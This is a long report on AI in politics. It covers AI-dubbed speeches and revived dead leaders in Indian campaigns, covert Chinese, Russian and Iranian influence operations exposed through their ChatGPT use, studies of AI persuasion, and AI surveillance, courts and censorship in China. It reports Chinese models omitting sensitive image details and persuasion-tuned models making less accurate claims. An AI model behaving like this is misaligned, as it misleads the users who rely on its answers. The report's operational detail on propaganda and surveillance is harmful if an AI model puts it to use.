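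By March 2024 the BJP had used AI to dub Modi's speeches into eight languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, according to Business Today's *Technological leap* (2024). Modi plainly agreed to the dubbing. Deccan Herald reported that he asked a rally crowd in Telangana to follow an X account that carried his speeches in Telugu and to suggest improvements to the language. Business Today gives no audience figures and does not name the software the party used. If it was Bhashini, the governing party was campaigning with a taxpayer-funded translation tool, though the state could reasonably offer translation to every party.

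Modi has continued to use AI translation in office. At an AI summit in February 2026, software translated his speech into sign language as he gave it, according to PMINDIA (2026). These uses changed the language of his speeches but, apart from any translation errors, not their content.

### Dead leaders who endorse the living

The DMK and the AIADMK, two parties founded by or built around celebrities from the film industry, dominated Tamil Nadu for decades. Neither had a living leader as popular as its dead ones. In January 2024, an AI avatar of M. Karunanidhi, the DMK leader who died in 2018, addressed the party's youth conference, which drew a crowd of 500,000. Two days later, it appeared on a screen at a book launch and praised the state's chief minister, Karunanidhi's son M.K. Stalin.

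The Chennai firm Muonium made the book-launch video. Its founder, Senthil Nayagam, told Al Jazeera that it had trained a speech model on publicly available recordings and recreated Karunanidhi as he looked in the 1990s. Local party workers supplied the script and party staff vetted it. Both videos carried clear labels. The appeal was partly financial. The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) notes that AI revivals cost less than traditional rallies, and Nayagam told AFP that gathering crowds is difficult.

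The AIADMK answered in February with an AI-generated clip in the voice of its own former leader, J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. The script discloses the use of AI by having her thank "this technology" for the chance to speak, according to India TV (2024). She then asks voters to support Edappadi K. Palaniswami, The Week's *Ahead of polls, AIADMK releases Jayalalithaa's AI-generated voice clip* (2024) reported. Palaniswami rose to power only after her death, with help from one of her aides, so the party invented the endorsement rather than repeating an old one.

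Makers of these videos defend them as an update of an old practice. An AI strategist quoted in The South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025) said that politicians used to say what a dead leader "would have wanted" and can now show the leader saying it. He added that everyone knows the videos are artificial. Amber Sinha, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, accepted the comparison with old photographs on posters but told Al Jazeera that a synthetic speech goes further because it gives the dead person opinions. Sinha's argument is stronger, because voters can see who is making the claim and why when a politician says Jayalalithaa would have wanted something, while a speech in her voice hides this even if it is labelled.

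Indian law protects the dead against defamation but gives them no general right to their voice or likeness. Family consent would not solve the problem, because the relative best placed to give it may be the one who gains, as Stalin did. An artificial elder, unlike a living one, cannot refuse to endorse a successor or demand something in return, so in this small part of politics a leader can replace another person's cooperation with software.

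Parties can also use AI to recreate a rival's dead leader and turn him against it. In September 2025 the TVK, a new party led by the film star Vijay, released an AI video in which C.N. Annadurai, the DMK's dead founder, attacked the DMK and endorsed Vijay. The DMK had itself used AI to recreate its late leader Karunanidhi for politics the year before. A DMK spokesman condemned the TVK's video as a deepfake and a "cheap tactic", and said AI should be used for social good, not misused for politics, according to NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'*.

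By the April 2026 state election, the chief electoral officer was requiring labels on AI campaign material and promising to have misleading items removed within three hours of being reported or detected, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026). Vijay's party also sent a hologram of him to a town he did not visit.

At national level, the BJP has lately been objecting to other people's use of AI. In early November 2026 it accused the opposition Congress party of sharing an AI-made picture of a rally, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (2026). Later that month Delhi police opened a case over an altered speech by the BJP's president, Nitin Nabin, about relations with China and Pakistan. They did so about a day after the party complained, IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case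 over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reported. The police had fair reason to investigate, but they answer to the national government, which the BJP leads, and a party without that connection might have waited longer.

### Why the results prove little

It is hard to tell how much the cartoon contributed to Prabowo's win. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she would vote for him mainly because he was *gemoy*, and more than 60% of the youngest voters supported him in a January poll. But he also had the implicit backing of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo, whose son was Prabowo's running mate. The cartoon was one part of a professional rebranding that included caricatures and choreographed dances, according to Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand*. His two opponents also used AI.

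The same difficulty applies to Khan. His supporters may have turned out because of his speeches, because they were angry that he was in jail, or because they had always liked him. View counts can't separate these motives, since people who watch a five-hour party broadcast are mostly supporters already. Sandeep Shastri, a political scientist, made a similar point about India's revived leaders, telling The South First that AI strengthens existing views and does not shift preferences. He gave no measurements to support this judgement. Measuring the effect would take a randomised experiment like those Schiff and colleagues ran on false denials.

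Tamil Nadu's 2026 election shows why a party's victory is weak evidence that its AI avatars won votes. Vijay's TVK campaigned with his hologram and an artificial Annadurai. It became the largest party and ended nearly 60 years of alternating rule by the DMK and AIADMK, according to Fact Crescendo's *2026 Tamil Nadu Assembly Election*. But the DMK and AIADMK had also used AI to revive their late leaders, Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa, and they lost. Sarkar and Sundaram point out in *Making of a Digital Hero* that most major parties used digital tools, that Vijay had built a huge following over decades in films, and that many voters already wanted an alternative.

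## Covert propaganda from China, Russia and Iran that used ChatGPT

Prabowo, Khan and Modi campaigned openly, whereas a covert influence operation depends on people not knowing who is behind it. Most of the public evidence on how these operations use language models comes from OpenAI, which bans the users it catches and then describes what they typed into ChatGPT. Its 2026 reports cover a Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician, posts about American data centres, two supposed research institutes run by Russian operators, and seven invented journalists whose articles came from Iran. Outsiders have checked some of the publicly visible evidence, but the rest relies on OpenAI's own account.

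### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The same user also had ChatGPT polish reports on the harassment of dissidents.

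According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts. Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings and attack her stance on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians. They would stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs, which would also distract people from relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

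ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. The report covered all of the plan except the part about Inner Mongolia. It claimed that operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv in posts from late October onward, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right friends. In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a more natural Japanese version of the phrase. The original hashtag's appearance is good evidence that the campaign took place, because two unconnected groups are unlikely to have invented the same awkward phrase in the same fortnight. OpenAI did not think its models had produced any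 of the posts.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. A month after the launch, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views. Most of the tweets had no likes or replies, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some posts, since, according to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

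### Why the refusal did not stop it

The user's request already contained most of the plan, which people had devised and ChatGPT was supposed to refine. Posting insults under false names requires staff more than insight, and the operation had the staff. A report the user asked ChatGPT to help draft claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other updates mentioned similar teams in other provinces.

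The user's reports also described routine use of AI models on local machines for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody has shown which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the campaign against Takaichi. The campaign probably used some AI, because one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operators who were already using several models.

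ChatGPT's refusal was also narrow. It would not plan the campaign, but the user could still have it edit reports about such campaigns, which looks much like any other office work. A stricter model would have refused to edit the reports too, but OpenAI would then have lost its evidence, because it learned of the campaign from the reports the user pasted in.

If a model refuses a request, the user can take it to another company's model or to one on his own computer, much as a ruler can turn to another official when one refuses.

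### Many posts, few readers

The user described thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms, with millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands abroad. According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

These are the user's own figures. People reporting to their bosses usually want to look successful, so the admission of failure is more believable than the boasts about size. The 300 operators and the 50,000 posts come from different documents and may describe different teams, so dividing the posts by the operators would not give a reliable estimate of each operator's workload.

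Audience size is a poor measure of the harassment, because an attack on a dissident only has to reach that person. The user described operators making a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a living activist, and spreading them online. The Chinese service of Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, had reported such a rumour in 2023. In another case, the user said, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law. The user claimed that some targets posted less or gave up. OpenAI found three of the targeted accounts still active at the end of November 2025, but it could not check the claims about the rest.

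### Chinese posts about American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of users who were probably in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and complained on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks these users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

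They took a regional newspaper's reporting on the auctions that help set electricity prices, asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about it, and posted the results with links to real news stories. The hashtags included #datacentersuccess, which didn't fit a campaign against data centres. Many Americans really were worried about their bills, so the deception was mainly about who was posting.

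The other group ran what one of its users called a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. It asked for cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping, China's leader. It also asked for help designing software to monitor social media. Accounts linked to the group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

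Neither campaign got much attention from real users. OpenAI noted the irony of using American AI to attack American AI and could not say why the operators had done so. The operators needed a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a computer's location, to reach ChatGPT. Their willingness to use one suggests that Chinese open-weight models had not replaced ChatGPT for every purpose.

OpenAI has a stake in this story because it needs data centres and was itself a target of the false claims. Its report links opposition to data centres with Beijing, which could make sincere opponents look like dupes. But the company called the debate legitimate and acknowledged that the operators had exploited existing concerns.

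### A research centre with Russian managers

Russian operators put far more effort into their operation in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of an organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

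The operators hired local researchers for the centre, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, much of it original research. The researchers apparently did not know that their managers were Russian. OpenAI inferred Russian control from reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT about wage scales and decisions to hire and fire staff, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

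The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts of fake recordings. In one recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which spread during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

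Their most successful trick needed little or no AI. The operators said they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish article about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

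OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared in the press, but warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. NPR quoted Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that these "underlings" used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that doing so helped get them caught.

It is uncertain whether the Russian state ran the operation. OpenAI named no agency, but it noted that the operators often asked ChatGPT about Politology, a network that grew out of the propaganda business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had traced to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman cites leaked documents that show Russia's foreign intelligence service taking over Politology.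 If both links hold, this was a state operation, but OpenAI only suspects the link to Politology, and the evidence tying Politology to the intelligence service comes from a press report based on leaks. A separate investigation in July found invoices for Politology's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude but did not connect them to Dark Clark.

Many of the researchers and Lima schools would probably have refused to help Moscow, so the operators hid who was asking. This matters to the question of whether rulers need other people, because a government can trick people into giving help they would otherwise refuse, without needing a machine to replace them. Governments did this long before language models existed.

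A second institute, which OpenAI had exposed in August, took less work. The International Burke Institute claimed to be in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting it and told the model to remove any hint that they were Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked on the institute's site were copies of other people's work. An article on Germany called the country's traffic-light coalition government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

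At least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also appeared on the site. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

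### Seven Iranian journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation in the October report placed articles about the war between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles in English and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, which about a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

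OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters identified some of them. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and has since removed their author pages. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but only in a community section where anyone can publish without review. A post there is much weaker evidence of success than an article an editor accepted. The total of almost 100 also includes reprints.

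The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm or its client. The accounts appeared to be in Iran, but that does not prove the Iranian government paid for the work. NPR, Antoniuk and Johnson quoted no response from Russian or Iranian officials.

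### How far the messages travelled

The clearest evidence on what makes a post spread comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

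The same model wrote all six tweets at the same moment, so the quality of the writing can hardly explain such a gap. Audience size explains most of it but may not explain all of it, because the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views. There were also only six tweets, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random.

OpenAI compares operations using the Breakout Scale, which sorts them into six categories by how far their messages spread beyond the accounts that planted them. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

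| Category | What has happened | OpenAI's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts stay on one platform and real users don't spread them | Chinese cartoons about tariffs |
| 2 | Posts appear on several platforms without spreading, or spread on only one | Iranian comments |
| 3 | Posts spread in several communities on several platforms | Rybar (top of the category), Burke Institute (bottom) |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the message | Iranian fake journalists |
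| 5 | A politician or celebrity takes it up | Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

The categories describe how content spreads, not how many people it reaches, so an operation with a smaller audience can get a higher rating. In February OpenAI put two operations at the low end of Category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published their articles. One of them ran Facebook pages with a few hundred followers each. Rybar, which has 1.4 million subscribers, stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. A high rating also doesn't show that any reader changed their mind. According to NPR, the Russian operation was rated Category 5 because a political figure responded in public, and that politician was already on the far right.

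Ratings have nevertheless risen since May 2024, when none of the first batch of influence operations that OpenAI exposed rated above a 2, as The Record reported at the time. Better language models do not explain the whole increase. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more text and better translations but did not solve the main problem, distribution. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

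The Iranian articles show, though, that good English can help propagandists reach an audience somebody else built, because an editor with many readers will reject a clumsy article. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. An Iranian network that posted its own tweets did far worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that the network's tweets typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

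### Whether AI-written text persuades

A small audience would limit propaganda less if each reader were easy to convince. Two large studies published in December 2025 suggest that language models can change political opinions in conversation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position, and then rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved opinion by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. A month later, over a third of the effect of a typical conversation remained.

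Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than tailoring arguments to the individual produced. This training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

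In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues had voters in real elections talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland in 2025, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

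These results don't transfer easily to the operations OpenAI caught. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the model several minutes of attention, whereas people scrolling past an anonymous comment give it a second or two. A persuasive message also needs an audience. One video of Takaichi had four viewers, so it would have made no difference to Japanese politics even if it had been as effective as the best chatbot in the British study.

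*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack and colleagues in the journal PNAS Nexus, examined a real propaganda site, DCWeekly, which had ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. AI may not account for all of the extra output, because other things may have changed at the site at the same time. The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 American adults, who found the newer ones about as persuasive and credible as the old. Linvill, who commented on the October cases, co-wrote this study, so the two are not independent sources.

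Propagandists could try to hold conversations instead of posting comments, as criminals already do. OpenAI's February report described a scam, probably from Cambodia, in which an automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed Indonesian men on to human swindlers. The scammers had to pay for advertisements to reach their victims. None of the operations described here controlled a popular chatbot. A government that did would not need to advertise, because people would come to it with questions.

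### One company's view of its own users

OpenAI's cases come only from its own users, and they over-represent operators careless enough to paste internal reports into ChatGPT. More careful operators may have done better and never appeared in any report. But a campaign that reached tens of millions of people would be hard to hide from platforms, journalists and rival companies, so who got caught probably doesn't fully explain the low reach.

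OpenAI tries to match the operators' claims with public posts, which works for hashtags, articles and fake accounts but not for visits from men dressed as immigration officials. Outsiders can repeat the searches, as NPR did when it traced the Peruvian and Polish stories, but they cannot inspect the chat logs, which are the evidence linking users to posts.

OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. In its four reports from February, June, August and October 2026, it does not accuse the United States or an allied government of running an operation. It exposed an Israeli operation in 2024, so it does not report only on America's rivals, but nobody outside the company knows what else its investigators found. Better evidence of the operations' reach would have to come from the social media platforms, which know how many real people saw each post.

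## AI policing in China

The Chinese campaign against Takaichi depended on readers and found hardly any, but police surveillance inside China needs only data and enough officers to act on them. The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which officials used to find people to investigate in Xinjiang, a north-western region where some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. From late 2016 the authorities there carried out mass detentions, and credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million.

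Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs how the platform worked. The group obtained a copy of the phone app on which officers received the platform's instructions, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Someone who knew the app recognised the screens. The copy dates from November 2017, so it is evidence of policing during the detention campaign, not of policing in Xinjiang today. Human Rights Watch had no password and so saw no real records, and how the central computers work remains largely unknown.

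### How data became a police visit

The platform collected much of its data automatically. Checkpoints and cameras, some with face recognition, recorded where people went. Wifi sniffers picked up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, gates secretly copied the identifying numbers of people's phones while the owners showed their identity cards. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases.

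Officials gathered the rest of the data by hand. From 2014 the regional authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and the app prompted them to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice. The platform linked everything to the person's national identity number.

The platform then looked for anything unusual, such as a driver buying petrol for someone else's car. From July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang read each car's number plate and made the driver swipe an identity card. If the card did not belong to the car's registered owner, the platform alerted an officer, who had to find out why. The officer chose a reason from a menu (borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired or other) and recorded whether the case was suspicious and needed further investigation.

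Many other harmless things could trigger an alert, including using an "unusual" amount of electricity, staying abroad too long, having a relative with a new phone number or having a phone that disappeared from the network. The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some had a plausible connection to violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives, but others were people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

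The app called the resulting jobs "investigative missions". Depending on the alert, the officer might have to question relatives, write down bank details or search a phone for any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. The officer then reported whether the person needed further police attention. At checkpoints the app could instruct officers more directly to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

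Alim (a pseudonym), a former resident, said he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre about a week after police released him from detention. Officers told him they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home. Another former resident said her husband went to a camp shortly after police found WhatsApp on his phone. It is unclear from her account whether the platform had flagged him, because officers also searched phones on their own initiative.

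The face recognition was AI, but most of the platform seems to have followed rules of the form "if A, then B", as in the petrol example, which hardly count as AI. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central computers did anything more sophisticated. The platform also did not save much labour, since somebody had to follow up every alert. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

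### City "brains" and language models

More recent evidence covers all of China and comes mostly from public documents. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) draws on contracts, company filings and job advertisements. The researchers did the work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it.

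Many Chinese cities now have a "city brain", which combines cameras, sensors and official databases into one control system. Much of its work is mundane. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a contract for part of the city brain called for software to find illegally parked cars and street vendors. The contract also required the software to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", without specifying what kind of gathering. A city can therefore buy protest detection in the same package as parking enforcement, and residents who welcome the parking enforcement may never hear about the protest detection.

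In 2020 the newspaper of China's police ministry reported that Hangzhou's police system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its city brain. That month the police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers.

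These official announcements are good evidence that police have installed language models, but not that the models work well. Ryan and colleagues say this use is still in its early stages and think its main value is probably in handling large amounts of data quickly.

The government is also developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some. Its stated purpose is to monitor and control what people say in these languages in text, audio and video. The state is paying for the work because the markets are small and commercial models handle these languages poorly. These models could matter more than a faster city brain because they could reduce the police's reliance on people who understand Uyghur, some of whom may sympathise with the speakers they monitor.

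### What users asked ChatGPT for

Some surveillance plans came to light because people used AI to help write them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, possibly in China, who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the tool was for a government client.

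A second user, who OpenAI thought was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people in this category were travelling. The user did not define who counted as high-risk.

Neither user had ChatGPT do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either tool. OpenAI also doesn't know what technology the second user had in mind. The requests show what somebody expected a Chinese official to approve or pay for, but people who write proposals tend to promise more than they can deliver, and many proposals are never carried out.

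The warning model would not have been hard to build, though. At its simplest, it checks one list of names against another, and in 2017 the Xinjiang platform was already sending officers alerts about people who had left their registered area. The social media probe is more doubtful, since it would need continuing access to six foreign platforms that could block it.

Other users made less ambitious requests. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI thought the users had turned to ChatGPT as individuals and that their institutions had not adopted it. That makes sense, because Chinese police forces can use DeepSeek instead.

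### Courts and censorship

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every Chinese court to develop a competent AI system by 2025. It also promised that AI would only assist and never make rulings. It is reasonable for courts to want this help, because they have large backlogs, there are too few well-trained lawyers, and sentences for similar crimes have varied widely.

Shanghai had started earlier, launching its "206 System" in 2019. The software, built by the company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether evidence is complete, which could protect defendants. It also advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous the suspect is to society. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

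Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy, so lawyers can't easily challenge a danger score. The system also learned from past cases, and Ryan and colleagues fear it will entrench old prejudices, especially against Uyghurs. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect. In theory judges can ignore the advice, but they answer to the Communist Party, and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow the platform without question, even though early versions wrongly labelled some people high-risk.

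AI is more advanced in censorship, where software scans huge numbers of posts and deletes banned ones within seconds. Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own services. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built tools to do this and now sell them to smaller firms, so the government has created a market in which companies compete to make censorship cheaper. The companies still need human reviewers, and more than 100 job advertisements for censors suggest that these reviewers supply the political and cultural judgement that software lacks.

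The government also regulates what chatbots may say. Under a national standard from 2025, developers must test each language model on questions from 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions but fewer than 5% of permitted ones, so a developer can't comply by making it refuse everything. A set of test questions accompanying the standard lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

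Ryan and colleagues showed language models 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The Chinese models refused to describe the images or left out sensitive details more often than the American models did. They sometimes refused even when running on American servers, so at least part of the censorship is in the model itself and remains when someone downloads it. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT also toned down some answers, and DeepSeek's image model may have omitted details because it was too weak to recognise them.

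An omission may do more harm than a refusal, because a user who is refused at least learns that the subject is forbidden. Fergus Ryan, the report's lead author, calls omitting information in this way "informational gaslighting" in a CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

### The government's case, and who gave the orders

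The Chinese government presents the surveillance in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism, separatism and extremism. The region had suffered serious violence, including riots in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and a market bombing there in 2014. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials have also said that their systems target terrorists "with precision".

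Human Rights Watch replies that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can be an offence, and that most of the platform's triggers have no clear connection to terrorism or extremism. The second point is stronger, because police looking for bombers have good reason to ask who can make explosives but very little reason to investigate everyone whose relative has a new phone number.

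The best evidence of orders in Xinjiang is about the regional leadership. In August 2017 Chen Quanguo, then the region's party secretary, issued a directive demanding round-the-clock surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps". China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the surveillance platform. It had announced in 2016 that it was building a program to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch wrote to the company and to the former subsidiary that developed the app, but had received no reply when it published.

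National bodies have set the broader direction. In 2017 a central party commission assigned Shanghai to develop the 206 System. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which promotes AI throughout the economy and government, including in predictive policing. Under the plan, the party must lead the whole effort, which officials describe as guided by the thought of Xi Jinping.

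These official records leave no doubt that China's leaders want the police and courts to use AI. They do not show that Xi approved the list of triggers in Xinjiang or knew of any particular arrest. Local police departments also make many of the purchases themselves and leave a record of what they buy.

### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used that record to study whether the technology works. In *AI-tocracy*, they matched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make face recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. One, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

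The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It contained 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to start a boycott.

They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a contract, in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

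This pattern alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but gives the police no obvious reason to buy face recognition. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest probably led to the purchases.

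They took 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and noted whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure selected the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The weather alone predicted little, presumably because a fine day makes no difference if nobody has a reason to protest. The economists found a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, when they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted. Bad weather might also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy, but the result barely changed when they accounted for local income and government revenue.

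It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest, because the police buy more of it where they have had trouble. The economists therefore looked at weather that usually leads to unrest, and tested whether it had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more face recognition. Where the police had an average number of past contracts, a one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the number of contracts was one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had bought both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the software made no measurable difference.

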